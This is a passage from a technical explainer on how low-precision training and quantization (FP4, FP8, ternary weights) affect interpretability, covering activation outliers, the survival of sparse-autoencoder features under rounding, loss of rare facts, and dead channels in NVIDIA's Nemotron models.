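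Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated this at Anthropic with a 200-million-parameter model. Its stream had 1,280 dimensions, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them showed outliers, which the researchers defined as values above 6 in magnitude. They also measured the kurtosis of the activations:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ (variance)²

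A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails raise it. A vector made of features in random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, which means the outliers were tied to individual coordinates.

The team then tested possible causes of the outliers. Making the normalization independent of the coordinates didn't remove them. Another possible cause was rounding. Adding large and small numbers in the same coordinate loses precision, so a model might benefit from keeping them apart. But rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, and models trained with a rotated residual stream performed as well as the original, while their streams had a kurtosis close to 3. If the model needed special coordinates to cope with rounding, these changes should have hurt its performance.

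That left Adam, the standard optimizer, which adjusts the size of each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues thought this was the most likely explanation but had not proven it. A later experiment in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation. A 12-million-parameter model trained with SGD, a simpler optimizer that uses one learning rate for all weights, had no privileged basis.

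These experiments covered the 16- and 32-bit arithmetic of the time, so they don't rule out an effect of rounding in FP4. In FP4, rotation changes how values are rounded. An outlier of 60 in one of 4,096 coordinates forces its block to use a coarse scale. After a random rotation, it would contribute only about 60/64, or 0.9, to a typical coordinate, and no block would need a coarse scale because of it. Training could therefore favor some arrangements of features over others, for example by placing large features next to each other. This could happen without anyone designing it, but whether it does is an open question.

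### Working around outliers or training them away

Methods for dealing with outliers differ greatly in how they affect interpretability. Many leave the outliers in the model and only keep them from disrupting the arithmetic. NVIDIA's Hadamard transform is one of these, since it acts on the weight-gradient step and not on the forward pass.

Mean subtraction works around outliers too. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, found that outliers in a 600-million-parameter model came largely from an offset shared by all tokens. Late in training, this offset accounted for about 95 percent of the squared size of a typical top outlier in deep layers. Their method splits the activations X into the mean μ and the remainder R, rounds them separately, and adds up the results:

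X W ≈ round(μ) round(W) + round(R) round(W)

The method separates an offset, which is the same for every token, from the remainder. The remainder then gets a finer scale, so fewer weak features should vanish before they reach the next layer. But the offset stays in the model, and the method may even remove a reason for training to reduce it. After training on 100 billion tokens, the method's loss was 1.19 percent above BF16, compared with 2.05 percent for NVIDIA's Hadamard-based method.

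In TWEO, Liang and colleagues change the activations by adding a penalty to the loss for large outputs of each transformer block. The penalty is the average of (|a| ÷ 3)⁴ times a small constant, where a is an activation. An activation of 1.5 adds about 0.06 to the sum being averaged, while an activation of 30 adds 10,000. In a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the largest activation during training from 32,889 to 19. FP8 training failed without the penalty, but came close to the BF16 result with it. The penalty resembles the numerator of the kurtosis formula, so it directly discourages the heavy tails that Elhage and colleagues observed.

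The method is less necessary than the failed FP8 run suggests. Liang and colleagues used a deliberately simple recipe that put all linear and normalization layers into FP8. DeepSeek and NVIDIA have trained far larger models by using finer scales and keeping sensitive layers in higher precision. Labs may therefore keep working around outliers, and low precision would then hardly change this aspect of their models. The Adam experiments also suggest that an optimizer that treats all directions alike should produce fewer outliers, and a lab might choose one for reasons unrelated to number formats.

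### Would a model without outliers be easier to analyze?

Low-precision number formats will probably make future models harder to interpret with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models from five families. In the middle layers, a few huge values caused a single direction to account for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in activations. SAEs trained from different random starting points reconstructed this direction from different sets of features. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features that seemed most important to the output had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

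The huge values also make SAEs look more accurate than they are. If one direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside that direction ≈ reported unexplained share ÷ (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Total variance explained could therefore be a misleading way to compare number formats. An SAE on an outlier-free FP4 model might score much worse than one on a BF16 model with outliers, even if it captured the meaningful features equally well.

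Delisle and Tan also found a remedy that takes little compute, which is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a counterpart from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Across whole dictionaries, however, the share stayed between 44 and 68 percent. Outliers explain why the most important features were unreliable, but not why so many others differ between SAEs.

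*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that coordinates with a large average value can also leave many SAE features permanently inactive. On AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, 98 percent of features were inactive at the start of SAE training. Subtracting the mean reduced this to less than 5 percent. But for every language model tested, some SAE settings already produced no inactive features. Since researchers can subtract a mean or a dominant direction themselves, a model trained without outliers would save them only a little work.

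The drawback is that outliers seem to have a function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) links them to attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. Sinks may absorb an attention head's attention when no token is useful. Outliers carry little information about the text, and Liang and colleagues produced them by feeding a trained model random numbers. Still, they cite experiments in which setting 0.1 percent of outliers to zero increased a trained model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000 percent.

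A model trained without outliers must do this job another way or not at all. A replacement spread over many small activations might be harder to find than an outlier in a fixed coordinate. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the TWEO penalty and one without, then compare their SAEs and how much work it takes to explain what their attention heads do when there is nothing to attend to.

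### Do ternary weights make models simpler?

Ternary weights are appealing for interpretability because a weight of 0 means there is no connection, and all other weights in a matrix have the same magnitude. If the master weights follow a normal distribution, BitNet's rule rounds about 31 percent of them to 0. Sums of ternary weights times 8-bit integers are also exact and, unlike sums of floating-point numbers, don't depend on the order of addition.

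The zeros help less than one might hope. A neuron with 4,096 inputs would still have about 2,800 connections. Features are also directions rather than single coordinates, so the strength of the connection from a feature v to a feature u is

uᵀ W v

which adds up contributions from thousands of weights. This sum is rarely 0 even if a third of the weights are. For the zeros to simplify circuits, there would have to be far more of them, or the model's features would have to line up with individual coordinates.

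Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee for binarized networks, which allow only −1 and 1 for both weights and activations. A neuron in such a network only has to count. If k of its n inputs match the sign of their weights, the weighted sum is

k − (n − k) = 2k − n

and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when k reaches some threshold. A program can write this rule as a logical formula for every neuron, combine the formulas, and use a solver to search for an input that leads to a forbidden output. If the solver shows that there is none, the result holds for every permitted input, including those that no tester would have tried.

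Exact checks with a solver don't carry over to today's ternary language models. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently, and exact checks have mostly dealt with small image classifiers. BitNet also has 8-bit activations, and its attention and normalization involve more complicated operations than counting, so a solver would need much larger formulas.

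Even with a fast enough solver, researchers would have to define the property to be checked. They can easily specify that small changes to an image must not change its label, but they have no comparable formula for whether a language model is deceiving its user. A proof about outputs also doesn't explain how the network produces them, so researchers would still need to find its features and circuits.

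## What happens to a model's features when it is rounded after training?

Researchers can study post-training quantization by giving the original and rounded models the same text and checking whether each feature still responds to the same words. In the experiments so far, strong features usually survive moderate rounding, but weak ones often change before the model's average prediction error rises much.

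### How many features survive?

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) makes this comparison for Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times as large. Duan rounded the weights of all attention and MLP layers to integers of 8, 7, 6, 5 or 4 bits. The weights feeding into each output number shared a scale, set by the largest weight.

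Duan ran the same tokens (500,000 for Gemma) through the original and the rounded model and recorded the residual stream at one layer. Duan then passed both sets of activations through the same SAE, which other researchers had trained on the original model. The SAE did not change between the two runs, so any difference in a feature's strength came from the rounded weights.

For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its strength x in the original model and its strength y in the rounded one, over all tokens:

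c = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A feature "survived" if c was above 0.9, and it was "damaged" if c was below 0.5.

| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 7 | 81% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| 6 | 51% | 0% | 62% | 1% |
| 5 | 28% | 6% | 38% | 13% |
| 4 | 12% | 55% | 15% | 38% |

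The drop to 51 percent overstates how much the features changed. Gemma's median feature had a correlation of 0.903 at 6 bits, just above the cutoff, so a slightly different cutoff would have changed the result a lot. In Pythia, the share of features that survive at 6 bits rises from 62 to 80 percent if the cutoff is moved to 0.8, and falls to 44 percent if it is moved to 0.95. Features became gradually less faithful to the original, and none of Gemma's fell below a correlation of 0.5 until 5 bits.

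The choice of layer matters even more, so a survival rate from one layer is a poor summary of a whole model. Duan measured Pythia's features at layer 4 and repeated the test at layer 2, where 99.95 percent survived 6-bit rounding and 95 percent survived 5-bit rounding. Duan takes this as a sign that the result is not specific to one layer, but the survival rates at the two layers differ greatly. This may be because later layers work with the errors of all earlier ones.

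The percentages also leave out the rarest features. Duan counted only those active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens, which left 7,144 of the 16,384 features in Gemma's SAE. This cutoff probably excludes features that respond only to very unusual text, which might include signs of deception.

### Why do strong features survive?

Suppose a feature has strength a on a share p of all tokens and is absent otherwise. If rounding adds independent noise with standard deviation σ whenever the feature is present, the correlation is

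c = 1 ÷ √(1 + σ² ÷ (a² × (1 − p)))

For a feature that is rarely present, 1 − p is close to 1, and the correlation depends only on the ratio of the feature's strength to the noise. With σ = 2, the correlation is 0.98 for a feature of strength 10, 0.83 for strength 3, and 0.45 for strength 1. To reach 0.9, a feature has to be slightly more than twice as strong as the noise.

Duan's measurements are consistent with this. When Gemma was rounded to 6 bits, 92 percent of the quarter of its features with the highest peak strength survived, compared with only 5 percent of the quarter with the lowest. Duan also trained a simple classifier to predict which features would survive, using four statistics from the original model, such as a feature's peak strength and how often it is active. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, the classifier identified the survivor 97 percent of the time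 for Gemma and 92 percent for Pythia. Before rounding a model, a developer could use such a classifier to list the features likely to be lost.

Rarely active features were no more fragile than others of similar strength, and if anything survived better. This is consistent with the formula, in which a larger p lowers the correlation.

Pruning, which deletes a model's smallest weights, harms features in almost the same order as rounding does. When Duan pruned the smallest 16 percent of Gemma's weights, 39 percent of features survived, and the rank correlation with the damage from 6-bit rounding was 0.98. Weak features seem vulnerable to many kinds of small changes in the weights.

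This matters because weak features can still affect a model's answer, as the California feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Did rounding really improve Gemma?

Duan claims that rounding a model can improve its text prediction even as it degrades the model's features. When Gemma was rounded to 7 bits, its perplexity fell by about 6 percent, but 19 percent of its features no longer met the survival criterion.

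The original model's perplexity makes this hard to believe. Duan reports a perplexity of 46 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, which means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely tokens. Duan's figure is 459 when the text is cut into short chunks that give the model less context. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 8.73 for the same model on the same collection, so Duan's Gemma was predicting far worse than it should have.

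The reason might be a missing beginning-of-text token. Sathyanarayanan and Xu put one at the start of each passage, and Duan doesn't mention doing so. Models often use the first token as an attention sink, so leaving out the beginning-of-text token could disrupt them, but this is only a guess.

If the original model was already running badly, a lower perplexity after rounding doesn't show that rounding is harmless, because the rounding may have partly counteracted whatever was wrong. Duan found the same improvement in five samples of text, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But all five samples went through the same setup, so a fault in that setup could still explain the improvement. The feature measurements used the setup with the perplexity of 459, so Gemma's survival rates may also describe a model in an unusual state. Duan warns that the perplexity figures are not comparable with benchmark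 results.

The results for Pythia support the weaker claim that a model's features can change while its perplexity changes little, even if the improvement in Gemma turns out to be an artifact. Pythia's perplexity rose at every step, but at 7 bits it was only 2.3 percent higher, while 14 percent of the features had fallen below the cutoff.

Duan's method is also cruder than what developers use. GPTQ, a common method, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, 4-bit GPTQ weights raised Gemma's perplexity by 2.4 percent, while Duan's 4-bit rounding raised it by 46 percent. This comparison is rough because the baselines differ.

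Duan didn't test a block-scaled 4-bit format either. Gemma's residual stream is 2,304 wide, and if weights follow a normal distribution, the largest of that many is typically about 3.6 times their standard deviation. Duan's 4-bit integers go up to 7, so to cover that weight, the steps between them must be about half a standard deviation. In a typical NVFP4 block of 16, the largest weight is about twice the standard deviation, so NVFP4 has finer steps for about four fifths of the weights and roughly half the average squared error. More than 12 percent of features should therefore survive in NVFP4, but finding out how many would take an experiment.

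### Why can the same SAE still work?

Other experiments suggest that researchers can keep using their old SAEs on a compressed model. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested this on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by pruning half the weights in the attention and MLP layers. They left quantization to future work. At layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, an SAE trained on the original model explained 86.7 percent of the variance in the residual stream, compared with 88.3 percent for an SAE trained on the pruned model.

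The old SAE even did better on some tests of how well features separate concepts. One test measures whether researchers can change a single attribute of a city or a Nobel laureate without changing the others. On MLP outputs, the old SAE scored between 0.47 and 0.83, and the new one between 0.19 and 0.54. But the new SAE may have been poorly trained, which would make it easy to match.

The experiments in *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* are closer to Duan's because they involve rounding. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, rounded to NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 unevenly spaced values suit normally distributed weights. The share of variance that the original SAEs failed to explain rose only from 0.35 to 0.38 percent in the smaller model and from 0.42 to 0.44 percent in the larger one, even though rounding changed the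 activations by more than the SAEs' reconstruction error.

These results are compatible with Duan's because reconstruction error and correlation measure different things. Reconstruction error measures how well the old dictionary can still describe the model's activations, while correlation measures whether each feature still responds as it did before. Suppose an SAE describes an activation vector as 10 units of one feature and 1 unit of another, and after rounding it describes the vector as 10 units of the first and 0.2 of the second. The SAE may reconstruct both vectors perfectly, so its error doesn't change even though the weak feature has lost four fifths of its strength.

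Duan's pruning test supports this explanation. Duan removed 16 percent of Gemma's weights and found that most features failed the correlation test. Gupte and colleagues removed 50 percent from the same model and found that the SAE still worked well at the same layer. They used a gentler pruning method, which accounts for the usual size of each weight's inputs, but their different criterion for success probably explains most of the difference in results.

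Reconstruction can also look better than it is. An unexplained share of 0.35 percent is far below the 13 percent in Gupte and colleagues' test. A few huge activations may be causing the low figure, as in the models Delisle and Tan studied.

The number of dead neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero on every input, is another coarse measure. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared this number in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of models. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35 percent of neurons were dead in 16 bits and 23.43 percent in 4 bits. The middle and last layers of the models had hardly any dead neurons in any format.

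The number of neurons with a large influence on the output changed more, but in no consistent direction. Rounding from 16 to 4 bits raised it from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and lowered it from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad saw no drastic change overall. But the counts could be similar even if individual neurons' functions had changed.

### Does rounding error behave like noise?

The experiments so far rounded only weights. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations to 4 bits or fewer, which let them test the two mechanisms from the previous chapter, noise and deletion. They replaced the real rounding error with random noise of the same size in each coordinate. If only the size of the error matters, the random noise should do as much damage as the rounding error.

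In one experiment, researchers rounded the residual stream at a single layer to 3 bits, with one scale for each token's vector, and then tested induction, in which the model has to copy the token that followed the current one earlier in the text.

| Change to the residual stream | Share of copying accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 0.1% |
| Random noise of the same size | 68% |
| Real error with random signs | 70% |
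| Rounding after a random rotation | 98% |

Giving the rounding errors random signs changes their direction but not their size, so the damage must come from how the errors combine. Most small values round to 0, and each of these errors has the opposite sign to the original value. As a result, SAE features became 2.3 percent weaker on average at 4 bits. Noise of the same size made them 2.2 percent stronger. An SAE feature's strength can't be negative, so noise can raise an absent feature above zero but can't push it below.

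When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits, outliers again determined how much was rounded to 0. Between 93 and 98 percent of the values entering the last linear layer of each MLP became 0, which removed 19 to 31 percent of the input's squared size. A Hadamard rotation of the whole input reduced that share to about 0.5 percent. The remaining error behaved much more like noise and damaged copying about as much as noise of the same size.

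The results without rotation probably overstate the risk in NVFP4, because an outlier there shares its scale with only 15 other values instead of the thousands in these experiments.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also provide some evidence that changes in features affect the output, which Duan didn't test. They reset the eight most damaged SAE features to their original strengths and left the rest of the rounded activation unchanged. Perplexity fell by 6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent when they reset eight random features instead. But the most damaged features were largely the most active ones, so the test shows less about weak features.

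### Which knowledge disappears first?

Perplexity was a good guide to which rounding method is better. In 33 of 34 comparisons between methods applied to the same model, the method that raised perplexity more also lost more accuracy on trivia questions. But the rise in perplexity was a poor measure of how much the model lost. With rotation and the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on the questions fell by 10 to 23 percent.

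Rounded models lost obscure facts more often than widely known ones. Sathyanarayanan and Xu asked four models the same 2,000 questions and counted, for each model's correct answers, how many of the other three also knew the answer before rounding. After rounding, three of the models lost 43 to 51 percent of the answers that no other model had known, but only 6 to 9 percent of those that all the others had known. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest of the four, lost 43 percent and 19 percent.

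Even among answers it had originally given with similar confidence, a model was far more likely to lose the ones that other models didn't give, so its uncertainty didn't explain this pattern. The odds of losing an answer fell by about half for each additional model that gave it.

Random noise removed the same kind of facts. In Llama-3.2-3B, it removed 506 of 777 correct answers, compared with 227 for real rounding error, although perplexity was almost the same (8.94 and 8.84). In the copying test without rotation, real rounding error was worse than noise, so we can't say in general which is worse.

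Sathyanarayanan and Xu didn't look for the features behind the lost facts, so their results don't show whether those facts depended on Duan's weak features. A fact that few models know may rest on a feature that is only just strong enough to affect the answer, but a fact can be rare in the training data without having a weak feature.

Finding the broken part of a rounded model can also be difficult. In a test where models had to look up a value in a list, restoring the 30 most important attention heads together recovered 59 to 74 percent of the loss. Restoring one head at a time almost never helped, and none of the 378 tested connections between heads recovered anything on its own. The damage to lookup is spread so widely that a search for a single faulty circuit would miss it. Damage to copying was easier to trace, because most of the important heads made a difference individually.

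### Is 2-bit rounding just a worse version of 4-bit rounding?

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that models rounded to 4 bits and 2 bits fail in different ways. They rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and studied facts that the original model recalled correctly and the 4-bit version got wrong. The correct answer usually remained among the 4-bit version's top five candidates, but with 2-bit weights it dropped to a rank in the thousands.

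The 4-bit model's computation still followed the same steps as the original's. The researchers compared the 50 main directions of the two models' activations and found a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that the directions span the same space. They could also correct the 4-bit model's wrong answers by copying the original activations into its early layers at the last word of the subject, such as a person's name. This shows that the later layers could still use a correct signal.

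With 2-bit weights, the similarity fell to nearly zero and the same repair had almost no effect. More than 30 percent of the values that switch MLP neurons on or off changed sign. The most active 1 percent of neurons had an overlap of only about 0.1 with those in the original model.

A description of the original model's circuits should therefore remain roughly valid after 4-bit GPTQ rounding, but not after 2-bit rounding. Duan's much lower survival rate at 4 bits doesn't contradict this, because Zhou and colleagues used a better rounding method and looked only at the 50 largest directions, which hold more than 90 percent of the activations' squared size. They deliberately left out the remaining, weaker directions, where many of the fragile features would be.

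### Do larger models cope better with rounding?

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that damage to important attention heads does more harm in larger models. The researchers gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and measured how strongly each model preferred "Mary" over "John". They then switched off heads that retrieve the correct name until direct support for that name had fallen by 0.5 logits (the scores a model gives possible next tokens) in every model.

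Other parts of the 410-million-parameter model made up for the entire loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was still missing from the output.

Part of the explanation is that some heads lower the score of a name other heads have already retrieved. When the signal for the name is weaker, these heads lower its score by less, which offsets some of the damage. They are much stronger in the small model, where they reduce the preference for the correct name by about 25 percent of its final size, compared with 5 percent in the large one.

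The evidence on rounding is more limited. In the 410-million-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues rounded only the weights of selected heads to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. Direct support from ten rounded heads fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The researchers report that rounding the heads shows the same trend with model size as switching them off.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that rounding one layer's activations to 3 bits destroyed copying ability in smaller models, but Qwen2.5-32B kept 98 percent of its copying accuracy. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding, but they compared models at the same amount of damage rather than the same number of bits. A larger model could suffer less damage from the same rounding and still be worse at compensating for a given amount of damage.

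None of this shows that larger rounded models are harder to interpret. Weaker compensation could help researchers, because they could see more clearly what a component does by switching it off.

### How much does this say about training in few bits?

Studies of rounding after training provide very little evidence about models trained in low precision, because all of the models studied learned their features in higher precision. Adapting to the rounding during training can make a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B stopped recalling facts when Zhou and colleagues rounded its weights to 2 bits, but BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which was trained with ternary weights, works well with even fewer bits.

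Duan's method also requires the original, unrounded model for comparison. A model trained in FP4 from scratch has no such original, and training a matching model in BF16 would not fully solve the problem. Two models can represent the same concept in different directions even if both are trained in BF16, so a frozen SAE from one would usually fail on the other. Researchers would need to train a separate SAE for each model and then match the features between them.

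The results are somewhat more relevant to models that switch to 4-bit weights late in training, such as DeepSeek-V4 and gpt-oss, because these models formed most of their features before the switch. But the survival rates are not a lower bound for them. Training after the switch rewards correct outputs whether or not the features change, so it could repair some features and move others further from where they started.

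## What has been found inside models trained in few bits from the start?

Researchers have compared the algorithms that low-bit and full-precision networks learn only on a toy arithmetic problem. The low-bit networks learned much the same algorithm but were somewhat harder to interpret. The evidence for language models is indirect, because nobody seems to have applied the same interpretability methods to two models that differ only in number format.

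### Addition by rotation

When Microsoft published BitNet b1.58 in 2024, some readers hoped that ternary weights would make models easier to understand. In the online discussion *supposing the 1bit llm paper pans out*, one commenter expected "a big boon for mechanistic interpretability" because a table of −1s, 0s and 1s is simpler than a table of arbitrary numbers. Li (2024) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, using one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

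Researchers already knew how full-precision networks solve this problem. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. It does this for several frequencies k, which determine how far apart neighboring numbers lie on the circle. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives the resulting score for each possible answer c as

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

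where the sum runs over the frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would leave little margin for error. With k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 still scores 0.998. If the network also uses k = 35 and k = 41, the right answer scores 3 and the same wrong answer only 0.83.

Li's binary network rounds each weight to 1 or −1, depending on whether it lies above or below the average of its matrix. The ternary network uses BitNet b1.58's rule. Both networks grokked, meaning they first memorized the training examples and later learned to solve new ones. As in full precision, they grokked only with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. A few frequencies stood out in the embeddings and output scores. In the binary network, attention scores and MLP activations rose and fell periodically with the two inputs.

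The low-bit networks were noisier, however. Li tried to describe each MLP neuron with a simple formula based on a single frequency. This worked clearly less well for the binary network than for the full-precision one, with the ternary network in between. Li concluded that the low-bit networks appeared less interpretable with the same methods.

Weight decay may explain part of the noise. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), it removes stray frequencies from full-precision networks late in training. A binary weight can't shrink to 0, so a binary network can't directly drop a connection it doesn't need. Ternary weights can be 0, which would fit the ternary network's lower noise, but Li didn't test this explanation.

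The frequencies in the embeddings are weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than they seem, because Li left the embeddings and the output layer in full precision. The network failed to train when those were binary too. The periodic neurons are better evidence, since binary layers produce them. Li also couldn't establish exactly which algorithm the networks had learned, and full-precision networks are known to solve the problem in more than one way.

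Li also argues that ternary training is unlikely to find a better algorithm, because a full-precision network can copy any ternary network by using the same weights. But a network that can represent a solution may still never learn it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at 0. Ordinary models could represent the same solutions, yet their circuits for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times as large at a comparable loss. Constraining the weights can therefore make a model much easier to interpret, but rounding them to three values doesn't seem to do so.

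### Has anyone followed this up in ternary language models?

No one appears to have published an SAE or circuit study of a language model trained from scratch with ternary weights. Ma and colleagues list the representational properties of such models among the open questions in their report on BitNet b1.58 2B4T. The model is public and has only 2 billion parameters, so cost does not prevent a study.

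Georganas and colleagues found that 42 percent of this model's weights are zero, which leaves more than half of its connections in place. BitNet's rule would produce only 31 percent zeros if the master weights followed a normal distribution, so training apparently leaves more weights near zero than that distribution would.

Ternary models also lose less performance than BF16 models when many of their weights are forced to zero. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) trained both kinds of model with at most two nonzero weights in every group of four. On the paper's measure, performance fell by 18.8 percent in the BF16 model and 5.7 percent in the ternary one. Ternary weights are therefore a promising starting point for much sparser models, which might have smaller circuits. But a model with 50 percent zeros is still far too dense for a researcher to follow individual connections.

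### Channels that fade away in Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA's engineers looked inside Nemotron 3 Super because they noticed during training that a growing number of weight gradients were exactly 0, and they wanted to know whether something was wrong. By the end of pretraining, 7 percent of the model's parameters, or about 8.4 billion, had zero gradients.

In some experts, the zeros appeared to go together with internal channels whose weights had shrunk toward zero. Each expert has 2,688 channels, which work like the neurons of an ordinary MLP. One matrix computes a channel's activation, and a second passes it on. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, the weights had shrunk in both matrices, so the affected channels could neither receive nor send much.

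To find the cause, the engineers trained two copies of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on 1 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and one in BF16. The NVFP4 copy had about three times as many zero gradients as the BF16 copy. When they switched a half-trained NVFP4 model to BF16, the number of zeros fell to the BF16 level. The BF16 model had many gradients below 10⁻¹², and NVFP4 rounded values that small to 0.

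The 16 × 16 blocks of weights contribute to this. If a block covers both strong and weak channels, the strong ones set the scale and the weak ones' weights round to 0. No error signal then passes back through those weights, so the matrix that feeds the weak channel gets zero gradients. Later in training, the engineers also found many zeros in the forward pass, where the weak channels' activations were lost.

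Weight decay keeps shrinking a channel's weights even when they receive no gradient. At the model's peak learning rate of 0.00045 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.0045 percent of a weight. With about 25 million tokens per step, a weight that received no gradient would halve every 390 billion tokens. Over a run of 25 trillion tokens, it would shrink almost to zero. NVIDIA suspects that weak channels fade faster in NVFP4.

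But the pattern can also develop without NVFP4. The released version of Nemotron 3 Nano, trained entirely in BF16, developed similar faded channels in its early experts. It also reached the same number of zero gradients that the NVFP4 copy had at 1 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's text says this happened at 10 trillion tokens, while a figure caption says 25 trillion. In this respect, FP4 training resembles longer BF16 training.

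### Do dead channels simplify a model?

Researchers don't have to explain a channel that has no effect. They can easily confirm that it has none by removing it and checking that the output stays the same. If the channel had been useless anyway, losing it would make the model slightly easier to interpret.

The gain could be offset, because if a model has the same features but fewer working channels, each channel has to take part in more features. If 7 percent of an expert's channels were dead, the remaining 2,500 would each carry about 7.5 percent more. The 7 percent is assumed only to give a sense of scale, since NVIDIA's 7 percent refers to gradients. This increase would be small compared with the 16-fold differences in circuit size that sparse training can produce. SAEs trained on the residual stream would still have the same number of coordinates to read.

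Some of these channels may have been useful on rare inputs, which would be more worrying. A channel that matters once in a million tokens receives few strong gradients, so it could fade before it is fully trained. NVIDIA measured the size of the channels but didn't investigate what they responded to. Someone with the training checkpoints could find out by collecting the texts that most activated the channels before they faded.

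The even larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* had other irregularities. Some experts in its first expert layer received up to about 12 times the average number of tokens, while others risked receiving almost none. The size of the residual stream differed by four orders of magnitude between layers, and partway through training it began to rise and spike in early layers. NVFP4 is unlikely to be the main cause of these spikes, because the early layers stabilized both in Nemotron 3 Super, which was trained with the same recipe, and in Nano, which was trained in BF16.

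### SAEs work on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

Interpretability tools have produced sensible results on several models trained partly in low precision. One is R1, the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the FP8-trained V3. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two SAEs for R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. The SAEs revealed features for behaviors such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. Strengthening a feature for quick answers shortened the model's reasoning.

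R1 also reacted in ways that Goodfire had not seen in other models. Changing a feature had no effect at the start of the reasoning and worked only after a stock opening phrase. Strengthening some features too much returned the model to its normal behavior, and strengthening them further made its text incoherent. Goodfire suspects that R1's training as a reasoning model caused both effects. That explanation is more plausible than FP8, but Goodfire studied only one model, so the experiment can't show which is right.

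OpenAI adapted its gpt-oss models to MXFP4 weights during post-training. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) offers Andy Arditi's public SAEs for the smaller model, each with about 131,000 features. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained further SAEs on the same model and had to adjust them because its activations were about 34 times as large as usual. If all activations grow by a factor of 34, the squared error that an SAE minimizes grows by a factor of 34², or 1,156, while the penalty on feature strengths grows only by a factor of 34. The penalty therefore needs 34 times as much weight to keep the same balance. Researchers can avoid this minor problem by rescaling the activations first. The large activations can't be attributed to MXFP4, since OpenAI has not released a version of the model trained without it for comparison.

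There seem to be no comparable studies yet of models pretrained in FP4, such as Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, although NVIDIA has published the weights.

These results make it very unlikely that low precision renders current tools useless, but they don't show whether the tools would have worked better on a BF16 version of the same model. Comparing with older BF16 models wouldn't help much, because a model's design can also have a large effect on its circuits. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found that the circuits for three tasks were concentrated in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share their keys and values, but spread over tens to hundreds of heads in models with standard multi-head attention. Nemotron 3 Super uses grouped-query attention, so its attention circuits could be smaller than an older model's even if FP4 training had made them larger.

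### FP4 models learn rare facts more slowly

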